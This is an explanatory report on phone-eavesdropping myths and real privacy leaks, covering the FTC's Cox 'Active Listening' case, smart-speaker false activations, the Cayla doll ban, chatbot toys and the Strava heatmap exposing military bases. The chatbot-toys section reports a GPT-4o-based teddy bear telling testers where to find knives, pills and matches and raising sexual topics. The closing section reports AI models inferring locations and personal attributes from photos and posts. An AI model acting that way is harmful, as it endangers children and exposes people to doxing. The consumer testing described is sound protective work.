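Maria has probably been looking at tents online. If her phone joined Tom's Wi-Fi, both phones reached the internet through the same address, and advertising companies use shared addresses to guess which devices belong together. If either of them has let an app upload their address book, a company may also know that they know each other. An advertiser could then show Tom an ad for tents because Maria had looked at them online, without any record of what she said.

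Tom may also have given away more than he remembers. Companies can follow a phone through GPS and nearby phone masts, so a visit to an outdoor shop can mark him as a likely buyer of tents. Some apps in the Northeastern test sent a location company lists of nearby Wi-Fi routers, from which it could work out the phone's position without GPS. If he looked at walking boots online, the shop's page may have contained the Facebook Pixel, an invisible image that lets Facebook track what people view and put in their baskets. Nearly half of the apps in the Northeastern collection contained code from Facebook.

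Data brokers add information about what people do away from their phones. They buy and combine records of purchases, addresses and interests, and sell lists of people who seem likely to want a particular product. According to HeySoCal's *Is your phone actually listening to you?*, the broker Experian holds data on hundreds of millions of people. An advertiser can upload a list of email addresses to Facebook or Google, which matches them to accounts and shows those people the advertisement.

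Tom may also have the order of events backwards. He or Maria could have scrolled past tent advertisements all week without paying attention, and one of those advertisements could have prompted the conversation. Tom would then notice the next one because tents were on his mind.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Even advertisements chosen at random would sometimes match a conversation. The number of matches depends on how many advertisements a person sees and how many products they talk about. Suppose that:

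- the person sees 50 advertisements a day, or 1,500 in a month
- each advertisement belongs to one of 1,000 product categories, all equally common
- at any moment, the person has talked about five of these categories in the past 24 hours

The expected number of matches in a month is then

1,500 × (5 ÷ 1,000) = 7.5

Someone who noticed only one match in ten would still notice about nine a year. In the survey by Segijn and colleagues, the average answer among people who had seen matching advertisements was closest to "several times" in the past year, which the questionnaire defined as four or five. Chance could therefore account for all the matches a typical respondent reported, although the inputs to this estimate are only plausible guesses. Real advertisements should match conversations more often than random ones, because companies aim them at people's interests and people talk about what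 interests them.

Many of the most striking stories involve a particular product. With 100,000 equally common products in place of the 1,000 categories, the expected number falls to 0.075 a month, or about one a year. If people notice one in ten of these, an individual would notice one about every 11 years. But in a country with 200 million phone owners, 1.5 million people would notice one in any given month, and some of them would post about it.

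A matching advertisement is weak evidence of eavesdropping, since people would see matches either way, though the calculation does not rule eavesdropping out. Talking loudly about cat food for a day and waiting for advertisements is not much better, because the person is now looking out for cat food. In a fairer test, people would discuss ten of 20 randomly chosen unusual products near the phone without ever typing their names, and someone who did not know which ten they had discussed would count the advertisements for all 20.

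### Active Listening

In 2023, Cox Media Group, an Atlanta broadcaster that also sells local marketing, began offering small businesses a service called "Active Listening". MindSift, a New Hampshire firm, supplied the service for Cox to resell under its own name, and worked with a third company, 1010 Digital Works. A business would choose an area, such as the ten miles around its shop, and the service would find people there whose phones, televisions or smart speakers had picked up their conversations about what the business sold.

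*In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint brought under consumer protection law, quotes the sales material at length. Cox argued on its website that because a phone must listen all the time to catch a phrase such as "Hey Siri", it could not ignore everything else people said. A phone does have to listen constantly for a wake word, but, like a smart speaker, it can do so without sending anyone the rest of the conversation. Cox also acknowledged that readers might be uneasy: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely."

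Some customers doubted that the service could work. Cox coached its staff to answer that well-known companies such as Amazon, Google and Samsung were among 570 sources of data, and that almost every app asks for microphone access. MindSift wrote some of the replies itself. In one, quoted in the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, it said that 40% to 50% of the behaviour data came from voice.

According to the FTC, the companies did not use microphones to compile their lists. They bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The local targeting was also false, because the lists covered the whole country and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the customer. A plumber in Orlando who bought a list might eventually have noticed enquiries from other states, but had no practical way to find out whether a microphone had been used to compile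 it.

Cox gave the public a different account from the one it gave its customers. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that its businesses did not listen to any conversations and used only anonymised data from third parties. When a sales presentation leaked in 2024, Willison noticed that its last slides described ordinary online advertising, in which the customer uploads past sales data, picks keywords and puts a tracking pixel on its website. He guessed that the marketing team had invented a grand name for this and got carried away by the metaphor. That may explain how the slides began, but it is harder to reconcile with the prepared answers for doubtful customers. Cox said that its local team had relied on a supplier's materials and withdrew them quickly, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

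The FTC announced the charges and proposed settlements on 21 May 2026. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two companies $25,000 each, $930,000 in all, to compensate Cox's customers. On 26 August the commissioners made the orders final by two votes to none. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) sets out the terms, which last for 20 years. The companies must not misrepresent:

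- the features of their marketing services
- how they collect or use voice data, including transcripts
- whether people have consented to this
- how precisely they can target a place

They must also keep any evidence that contradicts their claims. None of the three admitted the allegations, and no court tested them. But the regulator and Cox, in its public statement, agree that Cox was not listening to anyone.

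Cox had also told customers that people "opted in" when they accepted the terms of service for an app or device. The FTC rejected this, arguing that clicking through compulsory terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service, and that the companies would therefore have broken the law even if Active Listening had worked. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument in this case. The agency's position is still useful because it protects people whether or not a company has the technology it advertises.

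### What the belief does to policy

The false belief made Active Listening easier to sell. A business owner who already thought phones listened had less reason to demand a demonstration, and could take the sales pitch as confirmation. Nobody has surveyed Cox's customers, so how much the belief contributed can only be inferred. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Active Listening case as the thirteenth FTC case since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI, and finds that seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

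The sales pitch then helped to spread the belief, because news stories presented the leaked slides as a company boasting that it listened through phones. The FTC's findings remove that evidence, but they do not establish what other companies do. Accidental recordings by voice assistants, which led to settlements by Apple and Google, also give people a real reason for distrust.

Some people argue that the belief is harmless or even helpful, because it makes people wary of companies that do track them. Kröger and Raschke come close to this view when they write that it makes little difference to the person whether a company learned something from a conversation or from other records. Willison disagrees, arguing that people who want better privacy laws need to know which practices to campaign against, and that people resigned to an imaginary threat may ignore real ones.

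Willison has the better argument when people have to choose a remedy. Someone who blocks every app from using the microphone is still exposed to location tracking, the Facebook Pixel and data brokers, and will still see advertisements that seem suspiciously well targeted. A law against secret recording wouldn't stop these practices either. People who believe their phones are listening overestimate what advertisers hear and may underestimate what advertisers can infer, so even those who worry a lot about privacy can choose protections that don't address how they are tracked.

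There is less evidence that the belief has distracted regulators. A committee of the US House of Representatives did write to Apple and Google to ask how phones record private conversations. But in January 2024 the FTC banned InMarket from selling precise location data. In May 2026, the month it announced the Cox settlement, it ended a four-year case against the data broker Kochava with an order that restricts sales of data about visits to sensitive places without explicit consent. The public may be easier to distract than a regulator with specialist staff, but none of the surveys measured whether people who believe phones eavesdrop care less about data brokers.

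## Voice assistants and toys that kept recordings

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant sometimes send their makers private speech that nobody meant to share. For years the companies kept many of these recordings, and employees or contractors listened to some of them. People who suspect their phones of listening for advertisers probably overestimate what those companies hear. By contrast, many smart speaker owners knew they had a microphone at home but underestimated how long the company kept the recordings and did not know who could hear them.

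### From the wake word to a stored recording

The program that waits for the wake word scores each stretch of sound for how closely it resembles that word, and activates the speaker when the score passes a threshold. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental triggers, explains that manufacturers have to compromise on the threshold. If it is too high, the speaker fails to detect the wake word, and if it is too low, the speaker responds to other words. Even a very accurate program will make mistakes because it makes so many comparisons. A program that checks the sound once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so an error rate of one in 3,600 would cause about one false activation an hour on average.

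The speaker's light comes on as it starts sending audio to the company's servers, where programs may check again whether anyone said the wake word. If nobody did, the speaker can go quiet without answering, but it has already sent the audio. In tests of Amazon's Echo Dot, *LeakyPick* (2020) counted any other word that triggered the program on the device as a false wake word, because that was enough to send a recording.

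Amazon and Google add the recording to a history that the owner can look up online. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) reports that some entries in these histories were labelled as speech not intended for Alexa, so Amazon was keeping entries even when its own software had recognised the activation as a mistake.

Companies also had people listen to a sample of the recordings, to transcribe them and check the software's work. Accidental recordings are useful for this because they show where the wake-word program goes wrong, but whoever checks them has to listen to speech that nobody addressed to the device. In 2019 an Apple subcontractor with this job told the Guardian that accidental Siri activations routinely captured sensitive audio, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*

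### How often speakers activate by mistake

The most thorough measurements come from Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They shut seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, which came to more than a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers also logged the speakers' internet traffic and checked their online histories. They used the subtitles to discard any activation that followed a real wake word.

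The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is the worst result for any combination of speaker, wake word and show. It came from an older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" during the teenage drama *Riverdale*. Across all the shows in the American tests, the Invoke, which used Microsoft's assistant, had the most false activations, with 54 different ones in two rounds of 134 hours each. That is between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour, depending on how many occurred in both rounds. Echo Dots set to respond to "Alexa" had fewer.

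Some of the triggers sounded slightly like the wake word. "Pickle" activated a speaker set to respond to "Echo", and "going camping" activated one set to respond to "Computer". Many others had no obvious resemblance, and most did not work reliably when the researchers replayed the scene. The speakers also missed real wake words. Characters said "computer" 60 times but activated a speaker only 12 times, perhaps because the software is designed to ignore the word when nobody is giving a command. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of secret wake words or deliberate eavesdropping.

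Most false activations lasted a few seconds. On Apple's HomePod, one in ten lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough for about 25 words of ordinary speech.

The Echo Dots also seemed to learn. In February 2020 they no longer responded consistently to some scenes that had activated them in November. The researchers suspected that Amazon was adapting its detection, possibly by building profiles of the voices around each speaker. An update sent to every Echo Dot could have had the same effect, and the researchers could not tell from outside which explanation was correct.

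These tests used television dialogue, which differs from family conversation, and companies have had years to improve their software since. But Malkin and colleagues also found accidental recordings in real homes. They played owners a random sample of recordings from their own accounts, and more than 10% were unintentional recordings of noise, television or people talking to each other. The sample excluded recordings the companies' software had already marked as invalid, so the full share was probably higher. The median owner had 1,850 recordings and had owned the speaker for 14 months. At 10%, that is about 185 accidental recordings, or three a week.

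### What owners knew

Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019. Each participant installed a browser extension that fetched five of their own recordings, so they judged real clips from their homes rather than an abstract policy. The researchers had no access to the audio.

When asked what happened to a recording after the assistant answered, 48.3% of respondents correctly said the company kept it indefinitely. Another 41.4% thought the company saved it only temporarily, 4.3% thought it was not saved at all, and 6% were unsure. Only 44% knew about the web page where they could review their recordings. About 24% knew they could delete recordings there, and 8% had done so.

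Most of these owners therefore understood that a company received their speech and kept it for at least a while. Their usual mistake was about how long the company kept it. A YouGov survey of owners is consistent with this, though YouGov asked where the recordings went, not how long they were kept. In the survey, 63% knew that the manufacturer stored their commands on its own servers, while 12% believed that the speaker kept no record of a command after carrying it out.

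The Malkin survey was small, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Its participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and were probably younger and more comfortable with technology than most owners. They also had to install a stranger's browser extension, which may have put off people who worry more about privacy.

Some participants were upset by what they learned. "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording," one wrote. Participants accepted the company keeping 90.8% of the recordings for a week, but objected to permanent storage for 47.4% of them. They objected to review by an employee for 31.3% of recordings, about twice the share for review by a computer program. The public learned soon after the survey that Amazon's staff listened to recordings, and the news surprised people, according to *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, a study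 of attitudes to voice assistants.

After hearing five of their own recordings, 55% of owners did not want to delete any of them, so it does not follow that owners would have refused the speakers if they had known recordings were kept. Many said they had only asked for songs or set timers and did not care who kept those requests. The false belief mattered most to people whose recordings included children, guests or private conversations.

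### Germany's ban on a doll

People who buy a smart speaker know that it has a microphone, but a visitor to a child's bedroom would not expect one in a doll. The doll My Friend Cayla connected over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to a phone or tablet app that used the internet to answer children's questions. On 17 February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned the doll.

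The ban on the Cayla doll rested on Section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers transmitters disguised as other objects. The regulator considered whether the doll concealed a microphone or camera and whether it could transmit what it picked up unnoticed. *Networked toys*, from klicksafe, explains that Cayla met both conditions because its microphone was hidden inside an ordinary-looking toy.

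The doll also accepted a Bluetooth connection from any phone within range without asking for a password, so a stranger outside the house could listen through its microphone or speak to the child through its loudspeaker. In *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, the European consumer organisation BEUC called for other countries to follow Germany.

According to the law firm CMS's commentary *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, Section 90 covers possession as well as manufacture, import and sale. Families therefore could not legally keep the doll, even unused, and the regulator told parents to destroy it, which was harsh on those who had bought it in good faith. A password would have kept strangers out, but the doll might still have been banned because it would have remained a hidden microphone with a transmitter.

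The test depends on what a device can do, which an engineer can check by opening one and connecting a phone, so the regulator did not need to prove that anyone had spied through a Cayla. A Furby would have passed because it could not transmit sound. A smart speaker would probably pass too because it is not disguised as something else, even though its manufacturer may store years of a family's speech. The law was well suited to hidden microphones but did not address speaker owners' common mistake about retention.

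Later that year the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) also banned the sale of children's watches that let a parent listen in through an app. In this case it had evidence that parents had actually used the watches to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons.

### Amazon and children's recordings

In a 2023 case, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to tell parents what data they collect from young children, to delete it on request, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. An FTC official quoted by the Justice Department said that the law did not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

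Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. As the FTC sets out, the order also:

- bans Amazon from using voice, location or children's data to create or improve a product after a customer has asked for its deletion
- requires it to delete inactive Alexa accounts belonging to children
- requires it to tell users about the case

Amazon denied breaking the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*.

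If the government's account is right, even parents who found the delete button wrongly believed that Amazon had erased all of their children's recordings. These parents knew more than most of the owners in Malkin's survey, but they could not check whether the deletion was complete. Clearer instructions would not have corrected their belief, because the instructions themselves were misleading. Ordering the company to carry out the deletion is a better remedy.

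### What the Siri and Google settlements established

In 2019, owners of Apple and Google devices brought two class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Both concerned recordings that began without a wake word.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri. The final approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people in the United States whose private speech Apple obtained or shared because of an unintended Siri activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Apple also agreed to delete recordings from before October 2019 and to explain how users can choose to share audio to improve Siri, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). People filed 2.4 million claims. Payments were about $8 per device, for up to five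 devices, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a privacy lawsuit over its Assistant, and a judge gave final approval on 13 October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. People who bought Google's devices should get between $18 and $56, even if their device never recorded anything by accident. Those who claim only because Google recorded them by mistake, or let an outside reviewer hear them, should get between $2 and $10. Buyers had the stronger position in court, where the judge let them sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition but refused to let people with accidental recordings do the same.

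Apple and Google denied all the allegations, and neither settlement established that either company used recordings to target advertisements. Some of the people suing Apple claimed this, and Scientific American mentions someone who saw an advertisement for a surgical treatment after discussing it with a doctor, but the order in the Apple case makes no finding about advertising. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports a similar allegation against Google. In the Google case, the same court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* omits advertising from its summary of the claims and states that the court had not decided who was right.

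A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more, so the size of a settlement is poor evidence for any particular allegation. The evidence for accidental recording is much better, because independent researchers measured it in the laboratory and in owners' accounts. People who take the $95 million settlement as proof that Siri listens for advertisers are confusing an unproven claim with the well-supported one about accidental recording.

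### Toys built on chatbots

In 2015 Mattel released Hello Barbie, a doll that sent a child's speech to a server while the child held down the doll's belt buckle. The doll replied with one of thousands of scripted lines. Mattel withdrew it after a backlash over privacy and hacking. Newer toys use large language models, so nobody writes their replies in advance.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four of these toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. One could not stay connected to the internet. The other three differed in how they listened and in what their makers disclosed about data:

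| Toy | When it records | What the maker discloses about retention |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | While someone holds down a button in its paw | The researchers found nothing |
| Miko 3, a small robot with a screen | From the wake word until 10 seconds after the person stops speaking | It may store biometric data, such as facial data, for up to three years |
| Grok, a plush rocket from Curio | Whenever it is on | It deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days, unless parents delete them sooner |

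Grok, a toy unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, surprised the researchers by joining in a nearby conversation, yet its maker explains most clearly what it deletes. Kumma gives a child the most control over when it records, but its maker told parents nothing about what happens to the recording. Parents can therefore learn little about what happens to recordings just from how a toy listens.

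Talking to the toy is also a poor way to find out what it keeps. One researcher told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked it what his favourite colour was. It replied that it did not know, apparently because its software had not included the earlier message in the context. A parent who saw this might think that the robot kept nothing, although the company's policy allows the company to store a child's biometric data for years. The parents' app could also mislead them. It reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour, and its daily time limit did not apply to the robot.

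The tests also found that Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it discussed sexually explicit topics in detail and brought up some of them itself. The researchers were adults who deliberately kept asking, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask in the same way. The results therefore do not show how often a child would hear such content.

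The chatbot toy Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. This kind of error on a smart speaker might send a few seconds of speech to a company, but on a chatbot toy it can also change what a five-year-old hears.

The National (2025) reports that FoloToy changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit, and according to Santa Clara University, the bear was back on sale about a week later. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, separately tested three toys, including Miko 3, and found that some were always listening and all collected data on children. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, cites studies in which children did not fully understand that such toys were recording them.

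In 2025 the FTC took action against Apitor, a toy company, for allegedly collecting the locations of thousands of children without their parents' consent. In September the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. In October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban chatbot companions for minors. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let toy companies use its models in products for them if the companies followed its rules on keeping minors safe.

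The bill was a precaution because, as Murray and colleagues point out, it was too early for long-term evidence on how chatbots affect children. Caution about a talking bear, like caution about the Furby, does little harm, but a 17-year-old may have more to gain from a chatbot. The FTC's inquiry could produce some of the missing evidence, because the agency can demand information that a researcher cannot get from a shop-bought toy.

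### Rules that someone can check

Regulators can test when a device records far more easily than they can check how long a company keeps the recordings. Dubois and colleagues counted false activations by playing television shows near the devices and monitoring them with a camera and a router. A safety agency could repeat their test on every new model and set a maximum rate. It could also require a push-to-talk button on toys and confirm in minutes that the button works. But testing a Curio toy rocket cannot confirm that the company deletes the audio. To check deletion, a regulator needs access to the company's systems or the power to demand its records.

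Some design changes would reduce the need to trust the company. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the second check for the wake word on the speaker itself, so that it could reject a false activation before any audio left the house. They also suggest letting owners choose the speaker's sensitivity.

These changes would also protect people who never agreed to a privacy policy. In Malkin's sample, 4.3% of the recordings were mainly of guests. An owner can read the policy, change the settings and delete old recordings, but a guest may not know there is a speaker in the room.

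## Fitness trackers that revealed military sites

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of where its users ran and cycled. Soldiers' exercise routes on the map revealed the locations of military bases in Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The US military's signals agency had once banned the Furby as a recording device, but the military let staff wear fitness trackers in rooms where they handled secrets, as long as the trackers had no camera or microphone. The military underestimated what a company could reveal by combining many people's routes.

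### How Strava made the map

A phone or watch running Strava calculates its position from GPS satellite signals and saves a list of positions and times. The user then uploads this route. To make its Global Heatmap, Strava overlaid routes recorded between 2015 and September 2017 and made places with more activity brighter. The map used 13 trillion GPS points, according to a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2018). It showed no names or live movements.

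According to FlowingData (2017), the new version of Strava's map doubled the resolution and drew each activity as a continuous path instead of separate points. Strava also improved the normalisation, which scales activity counts into a range of brightness. Without scaling, a lane with a hundred runs would be invisible next to a park path with a million. These changes helped cyclists find quiet roads, but they also made a track around a remote outpost easier to see.

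Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, found the map through a mapping blog. His father remarked that it showed where rich white people were, according to *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging* (Sly, 2018). Ruser wondered whether it also showed American soldiers and zoomed in on Syria, which "sort of lit up like a Christmas tree". He tweeted about this on 27 January 2018, and other people began searching the map for bases they knew.

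The US outpost at Tanf, in the Syrian desert, appeared on the map as a bright oblong, probably because soldiers jogged or patrolled around its edge. In Afghanistan, lines between bases suggested supply routes. Many of the bases were already publicly known, but the map added detail about where people gathered inside them and which roads they used.

The map also showed military sites unevenly. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that even small American bases showed up, while a huge Russian camp near the Ukrainian border barely did, although thousands of soldiers had passed through it. A dark area on the map could therefore be empty or full of soldiers who did not use Strava.

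### How few runners it takes

Suppose an outpost measures 500 metres by 300 metres, in a desert where nobody else uses the app. Its perimeter is

2 × (500 + 300) = 1,600 metres

If a soldier runs at 3 metres per second and their watch saves a position every second, it records a point every 3 metres. One lap produces about 530 points, enough to draw its outline. Three soldiers who each run four laps twice a week add 1,248 laps in a year. In a city, other people's runs would hide those laps.

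Adding more runs also makes the outline more accurate. If each position is off by about 5 metres, and the errors on different laps are independent, the average of n laps is off by about

5 ÷ √n metres

or half a metre after 100 laps. Real GPS errors are partly shared between laps, so the improvement would be smaller, but more runners still make the base easier to see.

It is less clear whether one person's activity is enough to show on the map. Strava told Canadian Cycling Magazine that the map shows no activity unless several people have been active in a place (*Strava Heatmaps might be giving away more information than you think*, 2023). But Childs, Nolting and Das report in *Heat Marks the Spot* (2023) that one person's routes can be clearly visible where few people use the app. They identified the only active user in a town by searching Strava for people who listed it as their home, so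 they could have missed other users, such as a housemate or a visitor.

Childs and his co-authors also measured how well the map reveals home addresses. In three US states, they found 143,799 places where a route seemed to begin at a house. They compared these with the addresses of 11,165 Strava users they had matched to voter records, and 31.7% of the users lived within 100 metres of such a place. The researchers checked 20 of the matches by hand and confirmed 17, so the true figure is perhaps 27%.

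One remedy they suggest is to show a path only if a minimum number of people have used it. That would protect a lone jogger's address but not the imaginary outpost, where three soldiers would satisfy a minimum of three. Anonymity protects facts about individuals, but the outpost's secret is that anyone is there at all, which an enemy can learn without knowing the soldiers' names.

### What the US military had allowed

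The Pentagon had encouraged its staff to wear trackers, and in 2013 it handed out 2,500 Fitbits in an anti-obesity trial. In 2015 the U.S. Navy authorised trackers in spaces within the United States where people discussed classified information. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Introduction and Use of Wearable Fitness Devices* (2016) then allowed them in offices cleared for information up to top secret. The devices could not have a camera or microphone, and wearers had to switch off all wireless functions except Bluetooth. An accompanying Q&A confirmed that GPS was acceptable.

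The Marine Corps issued a similar rule in May 2016. *Marines Can Now Wear Fitbits, Jawbone Ups More Places* (2016) lists "GPS (receive-only)" among the features the rule permitted. The label is accurate, since a GPS receiver transmits nothing, but a watch can store the route and pass it to a phone hours later, and the phone can send it to Strava. The Pentagon's guidance prohibited syncing in or near classified spaces, but a wearer could still upload the route from elsewhere that evening.

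The guidance was reasonable for the offices it covered, because it was meant to protect conversations and documents, and the Pentagon's location is public. But the location of a hidden outpost is itself sensitive, and checking for microphones does not protect it.

The commander of an Air National Guard wing in New Jersey was more cautious. He kept his ban on trackers in classified areas, mainly because the new permission came with so many conditions (Neumann, 2016, *Fitness/Activity Trackers are Not Authorized to be Worn in Classified Areas*).

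Six months before Ruser's tweet, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, published an audit called *Internet of Things* (2017). Defence officials told the auditors that they worried about devices revealing where troops were. A 2016 Pentagon policy paper had also warned that an enemy could combine data from many devices to learn about deployments. Pentagon rules required regular surveys of what an enemy could piece together from a unit's visible activity, but the auditors found that nobody was conducting them. Some people in the department therefore understood the risk, but its rules on trackers did not reflect it.

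### The order of August 2018

On 3 August 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018), which took effect immediately. The order prohibits the department's personnel from using "geolocation features and functionality" in operational areas. It covers personal and government-issued devices, apps and services. The National Guard explained that deployed troops count as being in operational areas. They could keep their watches if they switched off the location features.

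Senior regional commanders, or people they appointed, could make exceptions. They had to complete a threat survey before allowing personal devices. For government devices, they had to consider whether the mission needed the feature and what it might reveal. Outside operational areas, the order left decisions to the head of each part of the department. According to Athletic Business' *Pentagon Restricts Fitness Tracker Use*, troops at large bases in the United States, such as Fort Hood, would probably still be able to use GPS.

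The order was better designed than a ban on fitness trackers would have been. It covered phones as well as watches, since both can reveal a route equally well. It also addressed the risk that location data could expose the routines and numbers of personnel, which no single run would reveal. And it let the military keep the benefits of wearables. *Use of Fitness Wearables to Measure and Promote Readiness* (2023), a Department of Defense report to Congress on its continuing programmes, describes these benefits.

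But the exception for personal devices relied on the kind of survey that the auditors had found nobody was doing. The order required training but did not tell anyone to check whether troops were still uploading their runs.

### Bodyguards, submarines and an aircraft carrier

Besides the heatmap, Strava exposed users through individual activities, which they can publish under their own names. In 2018 a researcher told Wired that he had used public Strava data to follow a French soldier home from an overseas deployment.

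In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde used bodyguards' public fitness-app profiles to trace the movements of leaders including Emmanuel Macron and Joe Biden. Bodyguards often inspect a hotel before the leader arrives, so a run that starts there can reveal where the leader will stay. In March 2026 the newspaper located the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in the Mediterranean from an officer's run on board, according to Sky News' *'It beggars belief'* (2026).

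British bases had the same problem. Layton reported for the radio station LBC that nearly 520 people had shared routes at sensitive UK sites, including 110 since January 2026 at Faslane, the home port of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Reporters traced one person to a particular submarine.

In August 2026 a Sky News investigation covered by Task & Purpose found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the area of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and some of the sites had come under attack.

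A Chinese report on the investigation, 红星新闻's *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), describes two cases. At Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan, 76% of the runs began or ended at one group of barracks, which Iranian missiles later targeted. An attack on the base on 17 July killed three American soldiers. In Bahrain, a US contractor moved from a naval base to a city hotel and recorded laps of the hotel grounds. Six days later Iran struck the hotel and injured two Pentagon employees.

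Neither case proves that Iran used Strava. Most people start a run from where they live, and barracks are an obvious target, so missiles could have hit places where runs began even if Iran had chosen its targets from satellite pictures. The hotel is more suggestive because it was not a military building, but anyone in the city could have noticed Americans moving in. Iran was also asking people in Jordan and Kuwait to report troop movements. Iran has not confirmed using Strava, and an unnamed US official denied that tracking data had played an important part in the attacks. The investigation does show that the information was available to anyone who looked.

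The evidence is more direct for commercial location data. In a letter of 14 April 2026, quoted in Dawn's *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data*, Central Command said it had received several reports of adversaries using such data to target or watch its personnel. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, calls this the first known case of its kind against US forces and thinks the data probably came from advertising technology or data sellers. A soldier who deletes Strava could still be tracked this way through other apps.

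### Why a known risk kept coming back

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the later cases, because the 2018 story was news around the world. RUSI's *Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran* (2026) quotes an analyst who called Strava a "very well-documented intelligence-gathering vector". *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (the5krunner, 2026) reports that one person at a sensitive British site even joked in a route's title about sharing the location.

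Training may still have been inadequate. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) examined ten parts of the US defence department and found that nine did not train staff consistently on the risks of publicly available data. But someone who knows those risks can still think their own run is harmless. They are nearly right, since one more lap adds little to a line already on the map. They also get a record of their run, while the danger is spread across everyone on the base.

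Strava's default settings make this worse. New accounts are public by default, and most users never change this, according to the5krunner's *Strava* (2026). A separate setting, also on by default, adds users' data to the heatmap, and Childs and colleagues found that the heatmap can include data from private accounts. A soldier who makes their account private may therefore wrongly believe that their runs are no longer on the map. Strava says it offers privacy controls and changed the heatmap after 2018, but it has not made new accounts private by default.

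Enforcement is difficult because a few people are enough to expose a site. If 97% of a force of 40,000 obeyed the order, 1,200 people would still be sharing their locations. But these breaches are public, so they are easier to police than most breaches that happen in private. Journalists found them by looking at the app, and a base's security officer could do the same every week. Weak enforcement therefore seems the easiest of these causes for the military to fix. Changing the default would also help, but only Strava can do that, and it would not stop people who choose to share.

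Blocking one app would not be enough. In September 2026, *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (The Brussels Times) reported that the travel app Polarsteps had exposed the movements of more than 30 service members from Belgium and other countries.

### What AI models can infer from photographs and text

Switching off geolocation does not remove the visual clues to a photograph's location. A person who knows an area may recognise a road sign, a type of roof or the shape of a hill, and current AI models can do this for places all over the world. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues found that leading models were better than non-experts at working out where photographs had been taken.

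Text gives people away by aggregation, much as the heatmap did. Suppose someone in a city of a million adults mentions in separate posts that they use a tram line that one adult in 20 uses, do a job that one in 50 does, and have a hobby that one in 50 shares. If these facts are independent, the number of people who fit all three is

1,000,000 ÷ (20 × 50 × 50) = 20

A clue to the person's age that fits one adult in ten would reduce this to two. None of the posts contains a name or an address.

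In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested language models on this task using real Reddit profiles. The best model, GPT-4, inferred attributes such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy on its first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones are probably more accurate.

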